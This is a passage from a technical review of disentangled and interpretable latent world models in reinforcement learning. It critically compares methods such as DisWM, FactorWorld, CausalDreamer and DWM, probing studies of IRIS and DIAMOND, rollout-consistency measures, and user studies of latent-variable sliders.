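|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisWM | Unlabelled video, then actions and rewards | Single latent dimensions | Yes, in the encoder | Latent traversals |
| FactorWorld | Paired simulations, true positions and actions | Scene, agent and outside objects | Yes, alongside the mixed state | Stability measures and probes |
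| CausalDreamer | Actions and rewards | Four blocks, by controllability and reward | Yes, but the dynamics model can mix them | Response to a new background |
| DWM | Actions | Two parts of each prediction | No | Response to swapped actions |

None of the four studies tested whether people could use the latent state to judge a forecast.

### Learning from recoloured videos

DisWM aims for the finest separation of the four, with one factor per latent dimension. Its researchers wanted an agent to learn about colours, positions and other visual factors from video before it starts a task. The videos came from DreamerV2 agents practising in simulators with altered colours, and each data set had a million frames. Training has three parts:

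1. **Pretraining.** A model learns to predict the videos without seeing any actions. Its beta-VAE encoder turns each frame into a code of 20 numbers, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from the previous one.
2. **Distillation.** The agent gets a new world model with its own 20-number encoder. An extra loss penalises the KL divergence between the pretrained encoder's code and the new one. The weight of this loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, so the new encoder can gradually depart from the old one.
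3. **Adaptation.** While distillation continues, the agent acts in its own environment. Its world model learns to predict images and rewards from recorded actions, and the agent learns its policy from rollouts, as DreamerV2 does.

The pretraining loss has three terms:

reconstruction error + β₁ KL(inferred state ‖ predicted state) + β₂ KL(encoder's code ‖ standard Gaussian).

The second term trains the transition model, because the term is small when the prediction from the past agrees with what the model infers after seeing the new frame. The third term is the usual beta-VAE penalty, and the adaptation stage has a penalty of the same kind.

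Wang and colleagues found that the simpler method of copying the pretrained network into the agent and continuing training tends to overwrite the separated features, particularly when the new environment looks or moves differently. Distillation keeps pulling the agent's representation towards the pretrained network's during training. It also makes changing environments easier, since the two networks do not need to share an action space. In the most demanding test, the videos showed a two-joint arm reaching for a target, while the agent had to control a seven-joint arm that pushes a cylinder.

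The tests covered this pushing task and five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The colours varied within a limited range and switched to a different scheme halfway through training. Wang and colleagues report learning curves in which DisWM learned faster and performed better than five other methods, including DreamerV2 with and without pretraining on the same kind of video. DisWM pretrained on videos of a walker, a reaching arm or a spinning finger always performed better than DreamerV2 without pretraining.

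An ablation tested one pair of tasks, in which the videos showed a walker and the agent had to run as a cheetah. Removing distillation reduced performance, especially early in training. Removing the disentanglement penalty from both stages also slowed learning. As with still images, intermediate values of β worked best.

These results show that the penalty helped, but not that it helped by separating the factors. The penalty also limits how much information the code carries, which can make a model less sensitive to irrelevant detail. An encoder with Rolínek and colleagues' tilted Gaussians could distinguish the two explanations, because it keeps the penalty but loses most of the separation. If an agent learned just as fast with this encoder, separated factors would not explain its advantage.

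The evidence that DisWM is interpretable consists of latent traversals. In the published examples, changing one number in the code changes one visible attribute, both after pretraining and in the pushing task after adaptation. Wang and colleagues give no disentanglement scores or probe results for these codes, so it is hard to know how typical the examples are, especially since beta-VAE's results depend so much on the random seed.

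The traversals also show the encoder's 20-number code, which differs from the state that the model uses for prediction. The disentanglement penalty applies only to this code. The transition model combines the code with a recurrent memory of past states and actions to produce a second latent state, and nothing in the training requires the memory or the second state to be disentangled. During a rollout there is no new image to encode, so the model has only the memory and its predicted state. A person might therefore be able to interpret DisWM's representation of the current image but not its predictions.

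Colour is also a fairly easy distraction for a beta-VAE to separate out, since it changes many pixels and varies independently of the robot's pose. Wang and colleagues leave moving video backgrounds to later work, although Iso-Dream had already been tested on them.

### Keeping outside motion out of the agent's code

FactorWorld, published in November 2026, deals with moving distractions. It builds on world models that plan in latent space. The planner encodes an image of the goal, predicts the latent state after each candidate sequence of actions, and ranks the sequences by how close their predicted states are to the encoded goal. But if a ball rolls across the room, this distance can change even though the agent has made no progress.

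Shi and colleagues measured this effect in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and in the driving simulators MetaDrive and CARLA. They started with recordings in which neither the agent nor the outside objects moved. Then they let one of the two move and calculated the mean squared change in the original latent state:

| Environment | Only the agent moves | Only outside objects move | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
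| MiniGrid | 164.8 | 62.2 | 0.377 |
| MetaDrive | 372.5 | 183.5 | 0.493 |
| CARLA | 371.8 | 34.3 | 0.092 |

These are squared distances, so the MiniGrid ratio of 0.377 means that the ball's motion typically caused a shift about 61% as large as the agent's motion did. In CARLA, the shift was about 30% as large.

To separate the two kinds of motion, the researchers recorded four agent trajectories and four outside trajectories in each scene and combined them in all 16 ways. This produces pairs of images in which the agent is in the same place at the same moment but the ball is somewhere else, and vice versa. These pairs provide far more direct information than ordinary video, but collecting them requires a simulator that can replay one trajectory while changing another, which isn't possible when driving in real traffic.

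In MiniGrid, the frozen encoder outputs 192 numbers for each picture. FactorWorld divides this mixed state as follows:

1. One network extracts a 64-number scene code. A loss encourages this code to be the same for all combinations of trajectories in the same scene at the same moment.
2. Another network calculates what the scene code contributes to the original 192 numbers and subtracts it.
3. Two further networks turn the remainder into an agent code and an outside code, each with 64 numbers.

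The main losses penalise changes in the agent code when only the ball's trajectory changes, and changes in the outside code when only the agent's trajectory changes. Suppose one number in the agent code is 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 for the four positions of the ball. Its mean is 1.1, and one loss reduces the mean squared deviation from it, here 0.03. A second loss gives extra weight to the largest deviation, here 0.3, because a code that is usually stable could still mislead a planner when the ball is in one particular place.

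A code that never changed would satisfy both losses perfectly. The researchers therefore use the simulator's true positions as labels, and train the codes so that small predictors can recover where each object is and how far it has moved. The agent's action must also be recoverable from the agent code. These labels give the codes much of their meaning, whereas with DisWM and beta-VAE a person has to work out what the codes mean afterwards.

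Shi and colleagues scored each code by dividing how much it changes with the other trajectory by how much it changes with its own, so lower is better. In MiniGrid, this ratio fell from 0.51 in the baseline to 0.13 for the agent code, and from 1.21 to 0.15 for the outside code. The outside code's results were much weaker in the driving environments, where its ratio fell from 30.6 to 10.7 in MetaDrive and from 7.4 to 6.5 in CARLA. It still changed far more with the agent's own car than with the other traffic, so its name would mislead anyone trying to interpret it.

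Even the more stable MiniGrid codes leak some information. The researchers trained probes to predict the ball's state from the scene code and the agent's true state. Adding the agent code reduced the error by 10% to 14%, depending on the probe. When the probes predicted the agent's state instead, adding the scene code reduced the error by less than 2%.

They also tried recombining codes from an earlier version of the model that had a decoder. If the codes are separate, combining an agent code from one picture with an outside code from another should produce the latent state of a scene that contains both. On unseen combinations, this version had an error of 0.193, compared with 0.172 for a baseline of similar size without the subtraction step. It beat the baseline only at reconstructing single observations.

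### What the separated codes add to planning

Making a latent state less sensitive to distractions can make a planner more consistent without making it more successful. In an early MiniGrid experiment, Shi and colleagues moved an outside object while keeping the agent, the goal and the candidate actions the same. The planner chose the same first action 40% of the time with the original latent state, and 90% of the time with a version that largely ignored outside motion. But the second planner reached the goal in only 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 10 of 50 for the first, though the samples are small.

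In MiniGrid, FactorWorld therefore predicts the agent's position and heading, the goal's location and the squares that contain walls, instead of measuring progress by distances between codes. A network trained on labelled images first makes these predictions from the original mixed state. The agent code then corrects the predicted position and heading, and all three codes together correct the predictions of goal and walls. The researchers call this arrangement semantic routing. An ordinary path-finding algorithm searches the resulting map for the best route, the agent takes one step, and the process repeats.

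The MiniGrid results below average five training runs of the prediction networks, each tested on the same 150 episodes:

| Input to the map predictions | Success |
|---|---|
| Mixed state | 78.80% |
| Mixed state with scene and agent codes | 81.20% |
| Mixed state with all three codes | 82.40% |
| All three codes alone | 78.93% |
| Agent code alone | 75.33% |

The main result for the separated codes is an increase in success rate from 78.80% to 82.40%. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from −0.56 to 7.76 percentage points, so it includes zero. Most of FactorWorld's advantage comes from reading an explicit map from the mixed state and searching it. Even before any separation, this raised the success rate by about 65 points over a standard planner that used distances in the mixed state, which succeeded 13.56% of the time.

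The agent code probably also carries a good deal of information about the scene. The planner needs the positions of the walls, and the last row shows that it did nearly as well when it had to get all its information from the agent code.

The researchers also tested whether the planner benefited from the information in the outside code. They gave the trained planner outside codes from other episodes, which described a ball in the wrong place, and average success stayed at exactly 82.40%. Replacing the code with zeros lowered it to 81.47%, a difference small enough to be chance. The planner still received the mixed state, which also contains the ball, so it may have used that instead. Accurate information from the outside code apparently did not cause the small gain.

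The driving simulators left little room for improvement. The mixed state already gave 99.33% success in MetaDrive, and adding the codes did not change that. In CARLA, adding them raised success from 97.56% to 98.00%. FactorWorld also reached between 91.67% and 100% success on four other control tasks, but it used controllers designed for each task, so these results are hard to attribute to the separation.

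FactorWorld's predicted map lets a person inspect where the planner places the agent, the goal and the walls. But the labels and the prediction network produce that map, and both work almost as well on a mixed state.

### Sorting a pretrained state by control and reward

Jha and colleagues built CausalDreamer on a 350-million-parameter model trained on video from 200 tasks. That model's frozen encoder converts each frame into 4,096 numbers. Four new networks each take all 4,096 numbers as input and output a block of 1,024, with one block for each combination of controllability and relevance to reward.

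The two controllable blocks also receive the previous action. A reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant blocks as input, and a decoder must reconstruct the original 4,096 numbers from all four blocks. Jha and colleagues then retrained the model's transition network to predict the new blocks.

Predicting the reward pushes the necessary information into the right blocks, but no similarly clear training signal separates controllable from uncontrollable information. An "uncontrollable" block can record the agent's position without receiving the action, because the frame already shows the result of the previous action. In Kooi and colleagues' model, a block without the action also had to predict the next state, so storing the agent's position there increased the prediction loss. CausalDreamer has no such loss when it learns its blocks, and the researchers did not test whether the controllable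 blocks capture the effects of actions.

They did test the reward side by changing only the background in two tasks. The two reward-irrelevant blocks accounted for 79% and 74% of the resulting change, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding halves of the original state. So the division works to a useful degree, but 21% and 26% of the change still reached the reward-relevant blocks.

The researchers scored planning on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. CausalDreamer raised the original model's average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered ones. Retraining the original model for the same length of time without the blocks gave 0.167 on the familiar tasks, so extra training does not explain the gain. On the altered tasks, the improvement came from those with a new background or object, while CausalDreamer did worse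 than the original on all three altered mazes. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in four entirely new environments. All these averages are far below expert performance, and the study reports no significance tests.

The agent still uses the blocks when it plans, but the transition network does not keep them separate. It can use the action to predict every block, including those labelled uncontrollable, and it can predict rewards from all four. Jha and colleagues suggest restricting these connections in future work. Even with those restrictions, a person inspecting the model would see four blocks of 1,024 unlabelled numbers.

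### Separating effects during training only

DWM separates the agent's effects from the world's by adding a second output network, called the world head, to an existing world model during training. The original output still predicts the complete next latent state. DWM treats the difference between this prediction and the world head's output as the action's effect.

Zhang and colleagues train this division with two losses. The first loss trains the world head to give nearly the same output when the recent history stays the same but the action is swapped for one from another example, and to give different outputs for different histories. The second pushes the world head's output and the remainder to be perpendicular, so that they do not encode the same information. This is an inductive bias, since the true effects may not be perpendicular in the latent space. The method needs recorded actions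 but no rewards or position labels.

The training improved planning not only for the sliding block but also in two other tasks with constant outside forces:

| Task | Original model | With DWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block on a slope | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Moving an arm against gravity | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| Crossing two rooms with a steady drift | 60.0% | 76.7% |

The forecasts improved too. For the sliding block, the error after 20 predicted steps fell from 1.03 to 0.34. When the direction and strength of the slope changed after training, DWM succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the original model. Adding DWM to a different world model with a pretrained image encoder also raised success by an average of 10.2 points. These gains are larger and more consistent than those from FactorWorld's codes, although each task had only 50 pairs of starts and goals.

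When Zhang and colleagues varied the action, the variance of the world head's output was at most about 1% of the full prediction's, so the head had learned to ignore the action. This does not show that the head predicts what happens when the agent does nothing, because neither loss compares its output with that outcome. A head that output the block's current position and left out the slide could pass the same test.

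DWM discards the world head after training and plans with the original model, whose weights training has improved. Someone could keep the head for inspection, but the researchers designed it to improve predictions and did not present it as a way to interpret them. The latent state remains undivided, so DWM shows that separation during training can improve a world model without making its state easier to interpret.

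### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Latent action models need no recorded actions, because they infer a short code for the change between frames and use it to predict the next frame. *DiLA* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates spatial layout from appearance, so the inferred action only has to explain how the layout changes. When the layout from one video was combined with the appearance from another, the result kept the first video's motion and the second's colours and textures. For simple movements of single objects, a plot of the inferred actions was recognisably arranged by direction and distance, but the method does not separate the motions of several objects. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the inferred action into four groups and trains them to respond to different kinds of change. It scored 0.68 on the mutual information gap and 0.88 on DCI, compared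 with at most 0.37 and 0.60 for earlier models, although low scores are unsurprising for models whose codes have only one group. Changing one group left the others almost unchanged, but the training does not determine what each group represents, so a person would still have to work out whether it is the robot's hand, the camera or something else that moves.

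## Reading world models that were never disentangled

Researchers still have to find out what each dimension of a disentangled latent state represents. They can also skip disentanglement and use probes to look for known quantities in an entangled state. Probing works on existing models and adds no constraint to training. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong.

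### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

Neither IRIS nor DIAMOND has a training loss that favours representing factors separately. IRIS compresses each 64 × 64 image into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, each chosen from 512 codes. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates the next image by gradually removing noise.

Zhang ran 10,000 frames of each game through the frozen models, recorded the numbers in every layer, and took the true positions and scores from the game's memory. For each quantity and layer, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small neural network, each time fitting them on four fifths of the frames and testing them on the rest. The same probes also ran on an untrained model, on shuffled labels and on the raw pixels. These are the R² values for Breakout, using the best layer of each model:

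| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
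| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The perfect probe results for the paddle and the game score are weak evidence about the models, because a linear probe gets the same results from raw pixels. The ball is a better test. An R² of 0.85 means that the typical error is 39% of the standard deviation of the ball's position, and the vertical position is harder to read. Both models did better in Pong, which has no bricks, where linear probes for the ball reached an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

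The raw pixels contain the ball, so their negative scores show only that this probe could not locate it. Each colour frame has 12,288 values, more than the 8,000 frames available for each fit, so a linear probe on the pixels can easily fit noise. Zhang also does not report whether frames from the same game could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, a probe might score well partly because some test frames nearly duplicate its training frames.

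In IRIS, probes on the tokenizer reach an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and probes on the best transformer layer reach only 0.85. The probes therefore mostly recover what the encoder recorded about the current frame, and are weak evidence about the transformer's forecasts. Zhang also acknowledges that probes on single frames may miss structure that extends over time, such as the ball's velocity.

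### Changing the state to see whether the model uses it

To test whether IRIS uses the information that the probes found, Zhang changed its hidden state in Breakout and measured the effect on its predictions. The change was

h′ = h + αw,

where h is the list of 256 numbers in a middle layer, w is the linear probe's direction scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. Zhang then calculated the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the shift. This divergence grew with α, with a correlation of about 0.97 for each of the three positions, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

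The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. For small shifts in almost any direction, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of α. If the values of α are spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is 0.97. A random direction could therefore give the same result, and Zhang does not report a control with random directions.

The divergence also measures only how much the predictions change. It could be just as large if the ball vanished as if it moved to the right, but only a move to the right would show that the model treats this direction as the ball's position. At α = 40, a shift along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as a shift along either of the ball's directions. This suggests that the directions differ in importance, but without a random baseline we can't tell whether the ball's directions matter more than arbitrary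 ones.

Liu and Chen (2026) set a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their model predicts how two discs move and collide, using a hidden state of 192 numbers. They changed the hidden state once, to represent a different velocity for one disc, and ran the model for 12 steps without new observations. The predicted paths had to match the simulator's paths after the same change in velocity.

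They restricted the edit to a few directions, which they found by comparing the model's hidden states with and without a change in velocity. One or two directions were not enough, but four were. With four, the edit met their criteria in two of three newly trained models, which was the standard they had set in advance. Random changes of the same size failed in all three.

The intended position edit passed the basic test in all three models, but so did a random edit and no edit at all, so without these controls it would have looked like a success. The velocity result is solid evidence that a model can use a mixed state in a way people can steer, though this model received numbers instead of pictures and was trained on examples of edited velocities.

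### Decodable is not the same as disentangled

A quantity is decodable if some predictor can recover it from the whole latent state, even if no dimension is dedicated to it. Zhang's probes combine all the numbers in a layer, so they could reach a perfect R² for the ball even if every number depended on both the ball and the paddle. Zhang reports no scores for individual dimensions.

The difference matters when we want to change a quantity as well as read it. Suppose the latent state for the square on the grid is (x, x + y). A probe reads x from the first number, and y as the second number minus the first. Adding 1 to the first number raises the reading for x by 1, but it also lowers the reading for y by 1. To move the square right without moving it down, we have to add 1 to both numbers. In the state (x, y), the direction for reading x is also the direction for changing it. Zhang's shifts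 along the probe directions may therefore have changed other quantities too.

The four directions that Liu and Chen found also do not keep velocity separate from the rest of the hidden state. They estimate that less than 3% of an edit's effect remained within those directions after one step, and that the rest had spread through the hidden state. They assign no physical meaning to the individual directions.

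Some information can be decoded only with a nonlinear probe. When probes were trained on one of DIAMOND's later layers in Breakout to predict the ball's horizontal position, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.91. The layer contains the position, but not along any single direction that a person could read it from.

If someone only wants to see known quantities, a good probe may work as well as a separate dimension for each. Separate dimensions are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label, because a person can look for them with latent traversals.

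### Accurate probes and broken games of Pong

Probes on recorded frames cannot show whether a model's own simulated games make sense. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked this for five agents, including DIAMOND and DreamerV3. They froze each agent's world model and let an independently trained player play Pong inside it. All five models made obvious mistakes. For example, the ball disappeared in DreamerV3's simulation, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's.

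Lu and colleagues also trained new players entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where the final score ranges from −21 to 21. DIAMOND's original player averaged 19.7, but the new one averaged −9.6. For DreamerV3, the average fell from −5.5 to −20.9. Each figure comes from one training run, and Zhang probed a different copy of DIAMOND. Still, it is striking that DIAMOND can simulate Pong this badly when the copy Zhang probed had an R² of 0.98 for the ball.

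The original players can do well because they and their world models train together. As a player improves, its model keeps learning from the new games, so the model mainly has to be right about situations that this player reaches. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models earlier while the players continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but another model, Simulus, did not, so training together explains only part of the gap.

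Another reason may be that the ball covers very few pixels. In a separate comparison that used the same data for every model, giving the ball's pixels extra weight during training improved the new players' scores with four of the five models. With DIAMOND, the average rose from −9.6 to −1.0. Beta-VAE has the same problem with small objects.

### What makes a latent world model faithful

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it would mean for a latent world model to be right. Let s be the true state, and let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder infers from observations of it. The environment's transition function is f, and the model's is f̂. They call the model faithful if it meets two conditions:

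- **Dynamics equivariance:** f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
- **State sufficiency:** different true states always have different latent states.

The first condition is the equivariance requirement from the symmetry-based definition of disentanglement. The second rules out a collapsed encoder, which would meet the first trivially.

Neither condition requires separate factors. On the grid, the mixed code (x + y, x − y) is faithful if its transition rules are correct.

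To measure how nearly a model meets the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC):

1. Encode the observations at the start of a recorded episode.
2. Give the model the recorded actions and let it predict the latent state H steps ahead without any further observations.
3. Encode what actually happened up to that point.
4. Compare the predicted and encoded states over many episodes, using R².

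As with any R², a score of 100% means exact predictions, and a bad model can score below 0%. LRC requires no labels, so researchers can calculate it without knowing what any latent dimension represents. But LRC compares the transition model only with the model's own encoder, which may have lost part of the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also use probes to test the second condition.

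### A perfectly readable state with wrong forecasts

To show what each measurement can detect, the researchers set up controlled failures in CartPole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The planner used the true simulator as its world model, and they then damaged one part of it at a time.

In the first case, the latent state is the true state, which consists of five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angular velocity, and the sine and cosine of the pole's angle. A probe's R² is therefore 1 by construction. The researchers added random noise to each predicted transition.

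As a simplified example, suppose that a variable has a variance of 1 and that each predicted step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors just add up, their variance after 30 steps is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, so LRC is 70%. If the errors are twice as large, their variance is 1.2 and LRC is −20%. The probe's R² is still 1 in both cases, because the probe is applied to the encoded state and not the forecast.

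In the experiment, the planner's reward fell together with LRC while the probe scores stayed perfect. This is a problem for disentangled models as much as for mixed ones. The latent state in this example gives each physical quantity its own dimension (two for the angle), and people know what every number means, but the forecasts are still wrong.

The other two cases show the limits of the remaining measurements. When the researchers scrambled the five numbers with an invertible nonlinear function, a linear probe did poorly even though the transitions had no noise and the forecasts were exact. A poor linear probe score therefore need not mean a bad model. When they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed because small errors in the starting state grew during the rollout, but the probe scores stayed high and the reward could too. So a low LRC doesn't show which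 part of a model is at fault or whether the agent will fail.

### High rewards with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three trained world models. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing pictures and predicting rewards, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction, and LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns without rewards or reconstruction. The tasks were CartPole, swinging up a pendulum, and moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). For each task, they recorded 1,000 test episodes with random actions.

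DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their latent predictions were poor. In CartPole, for example, a TD-MPC2 variant given a single image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 earned by a variant given the complete true state. But the first variant's LRC fell from 79.5% after 10 steps to 5.0% after 30.

An agent can tolerate this because it keeps receiving new observations. The researchers also suggest that the networks for choosing actions and estimating future reward may compensate for errors in the transition model. LeWM has no such networks and has to plan with its predictions. When it learned from pixels, its predictions were not good enough to solve any of the three tasks.

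The probes consistently recovered velocities less accurately than positions and angles. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Most errors were between 0% and 7% for positions and angles, and between 3% and 22% for velocities. Velocity is harder to recover because a single frame doesn't show it. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one frame instead of three, their velocity errors rose to about 130%, worse than the control.

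Errors in velocity soon become errors in position. If a model's estimate of the cart's speed is off by 0.5 metres per second, its predicted position will be off by 30 centimetres after 0.6 seconds, or 30 CartPole steps, even with no other error. Within 30 steps, predictions from the pixel-trained versions of all three models visibly diverged from what happened.

The researchers gave the models the true velocities as an extra input during encoding to see how much this would help. LRC in CartPole after 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds, was as follows:

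| Model | True state as input | Pixels | Pixels and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The extra input helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM but lowered DreamerV3's score. DreamerV3's encoder received the velocities but its transition model did not, which may have caused a mismatch.

Planning can also fail when no velocities are missing. In another experiment, LeWM received the complete state of CartPole, scrambled by an invertible nonlinear function. With one layer of scrambling, the position error was about 0.5% and planning worked. With two layers, the error was above 1.5% and planning failed, although both errors would be considered excellent in a report on probes.

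The random test episodes may have put DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage, because these agents learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour. But the versions that received the true state as input scored above 95% after 10 steps on such episodes, so the choice of test episodes is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples from three simple tasks, not as evidence that all latent world models fail in this way.

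Even so, a screen connected to one of these models could show the cart in the right place without showing that the model's prediction for half a second later is wrong.

### Rollout tests and disentangled models

No disentangled world model appears to have a published LRC score. Jha and colleagues tested CausalDreamer in other ways. The closest results are the rollout errors that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues measured for ACF and Zhang and colleagues measured for DWM, a model with an undivided latent state.

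Comparable tests are more common for models that do not separate factors. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares predicted latent states with those encoded from real observations over 50 steps, and finds that LeWM's predictions drift visibly after about 20 steps. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) runs a similar test over ten steps on 1,500 episodes per task. Its changes to LeWM reduced the error slightly on three tasks and made no clear difference on the fourth.

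The nearest thing to a test of a structured model comes from Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*. Their model learns how fast the latent state changes, instead of predicting the next state directly, and it trains on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of single steps. In theory, different training runs should find the same latent state up to an affine transformation, which means that they may stretch, shift, rotate or mix its dimensions. The result is therefore repeatable but not disentangled. The table gives LRC one second ahead, averaged over the three tasks, and the reward on each task out of 1,000:

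| Model | LRC | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

So a model can predict latents accurately on these tasks without separating the factors. Accurate predictions do not guarantee success, as the CartPole result shows, and LeWM is an even clearer example. When Schmidt and colleagues trained it on their own recordings of Reacher, its LRC for that task was 95.2%, but its reward was only 21.

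A second version of world2vec, which uses a different method to prevent collapse, shows that predictions can also improve without the state becoming much easier to read. In CartPole, lengthening the training rollouts from 1 step to 40 raised its LRC from 0% to 88.9%, but the R² of a nonlinear probe for the true state rose only from 0.38 to 0.39. The model predicts its own latent states well, but the probe can't recover most of the physical state from them.

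In a separate experiment on 71 simulated chaotic systems, Schmidt and colleagues also replaced the transition network with a short list of equations. For a system where this worked well, they could write out readable equations of motion, but only after using the known true states to translate the latent dimensions into physical ones. This step therefore needs labels, as probes do.

Separate factors could still make a test like LRC more informative. LRC averages the R² of each latent dimension, weighted by variance. Suppose one dimension tracks the paddle in Pong, another tracks the ball, and the paddle's dimension has nine times the variance. If the model predicts the paddle perfectly and the ball no better than guessing its mean position, its LRC is 90%, but the separate R² for each dimension would show that the ball forecasts are useless. When the state mixes these factors, researchers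 can get a similar breakdown by probing the predicted states, but only for quantities they have already labelled.

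## What people can do with a readable state

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use a latent state by giving them a slider for each latent dimension. Researchers do not learn this when they judge a latent traversal or a plot by eye. The other evidence is less direct. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) read one agent's decision rules and found a hidden fault in agents that play Pong. In *Towards Physically Interpretable World Models*, Mao and Ruchkin (2024) trained latent dimensions to stand for physical quantities, an idea that Peper and colleagues developed further.

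| Work | World model? | Where the factors came from | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | No, decoders for still images and curves | Discovered in some models, supplied in others | People's understanding |
| Delfosse and colleagues | No, a policy | Supplied | Whether they could find a fault themselves |
| Mao and Ruchkin | Yes | Supplied | Prediction error |
| Peper and colleagues | Yes | Supplied | Prediction error |

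None of them measured justified reliance, or whether people rely on a model when it is right and stop relying on it when it is wrong.

### Matching a picture with sliders

Ross and colleagues call their task interactive reconstruction. A participant sees two pictures, both decoded from latent states, and a slider for each dimension of the first picture's state. Moving a slider changes the first picture immediately. The participant adjusts the sliders until the first picture matches the second closely enough, and may skip the question after 30 seconds.

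The researchers used dSprites and a new data set called Sinelines. Each Sinelines example is a curve made by adding a straight line to a wave, with five factors such as the line's slope and the wave's height. For each data set, they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder that takes the true factors as input. All three had five latent dimensions.

For each data set, 15 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, tried five questions with every model. The table gives the share of questions they solved, followed by each model's DCI disentanglement score:

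| Data set | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 15% / 0.14 | 51% / 0.40 | 75% / 1.00 |
| Sinelines | 34% / 0.21 | 63% / 0.40 | 83% / 1.00 |

People did much better with the true factors than with the autoencoder, by margins too large to be explained by chance. But the researchers supplied those factors. The VAE is the only model in the table that had to discover them, and the evidence for its lead over the autoencoder is weaker. Ross and colleagues set a very strict significance threshold because they ran 435 statistical tests, and the VAE's lead did not meet it on either data set.

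A partially separated representation can be confusing to control. In a small pilot study, one person found it confusing that two of the VAE's sliders moved the dSprites shape diagonally. The VAE had apparently learned something like the rotated code (x + y, x − y), though with curved directions. With such a code, a person has to adjust both sliders together to move the shape sideways.

The next experiment used images of handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. This time, each of 105 people worked with only one model. With five latent dimensions, they solved 38% of the questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN (another method meant to separate factors) and 62% with beta-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, came from a beta-TCVAE trained with the digit labels, so that one control chose the digit. Of these models, only the one with labels clearly beat the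 autoencoder by the strict standard, and only on a measure of how far people's pictures stayed from the target over time.

The published averages probably overstate how well people did with the autoencoder. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions about digits, and this removed more people from the harder conditions. With ten latent dimensions, they kept 42% of the people who used the autoencoder and 88% of those who used the model with labels.

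People can also solve some questions without understanding what the sliders do. Participants who didn't understand them moved the sliders one at a time and watched whether the match improved. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. Ten students who thought aloud while working on the digits gave better evidence of understanding. Several independently gave the same slider in the model with labels a similar name, such as "rotation", but the students named few of the autoencoder's sliders.

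### When traversals mislead

Ross and colleagues compared their task with one based on latent traversals. People saw a picture next to traversals of one latent variable, and had to say whether its value in the picture was low, medium or high. On dSprites they were right 56% of the time with the autoencoder and 60% with the true factors, so the traversal task barely distinguished a mixed code from a perfectly separated one.

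Another version replaced the traversals with groups of example pictures. On Sinelines, people then did better with the autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%). Participants in the pilot had matched pictures by eye without working out what the number meant. Some of the true factors are also hard to judge this way. For example, a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that has hardly turned.

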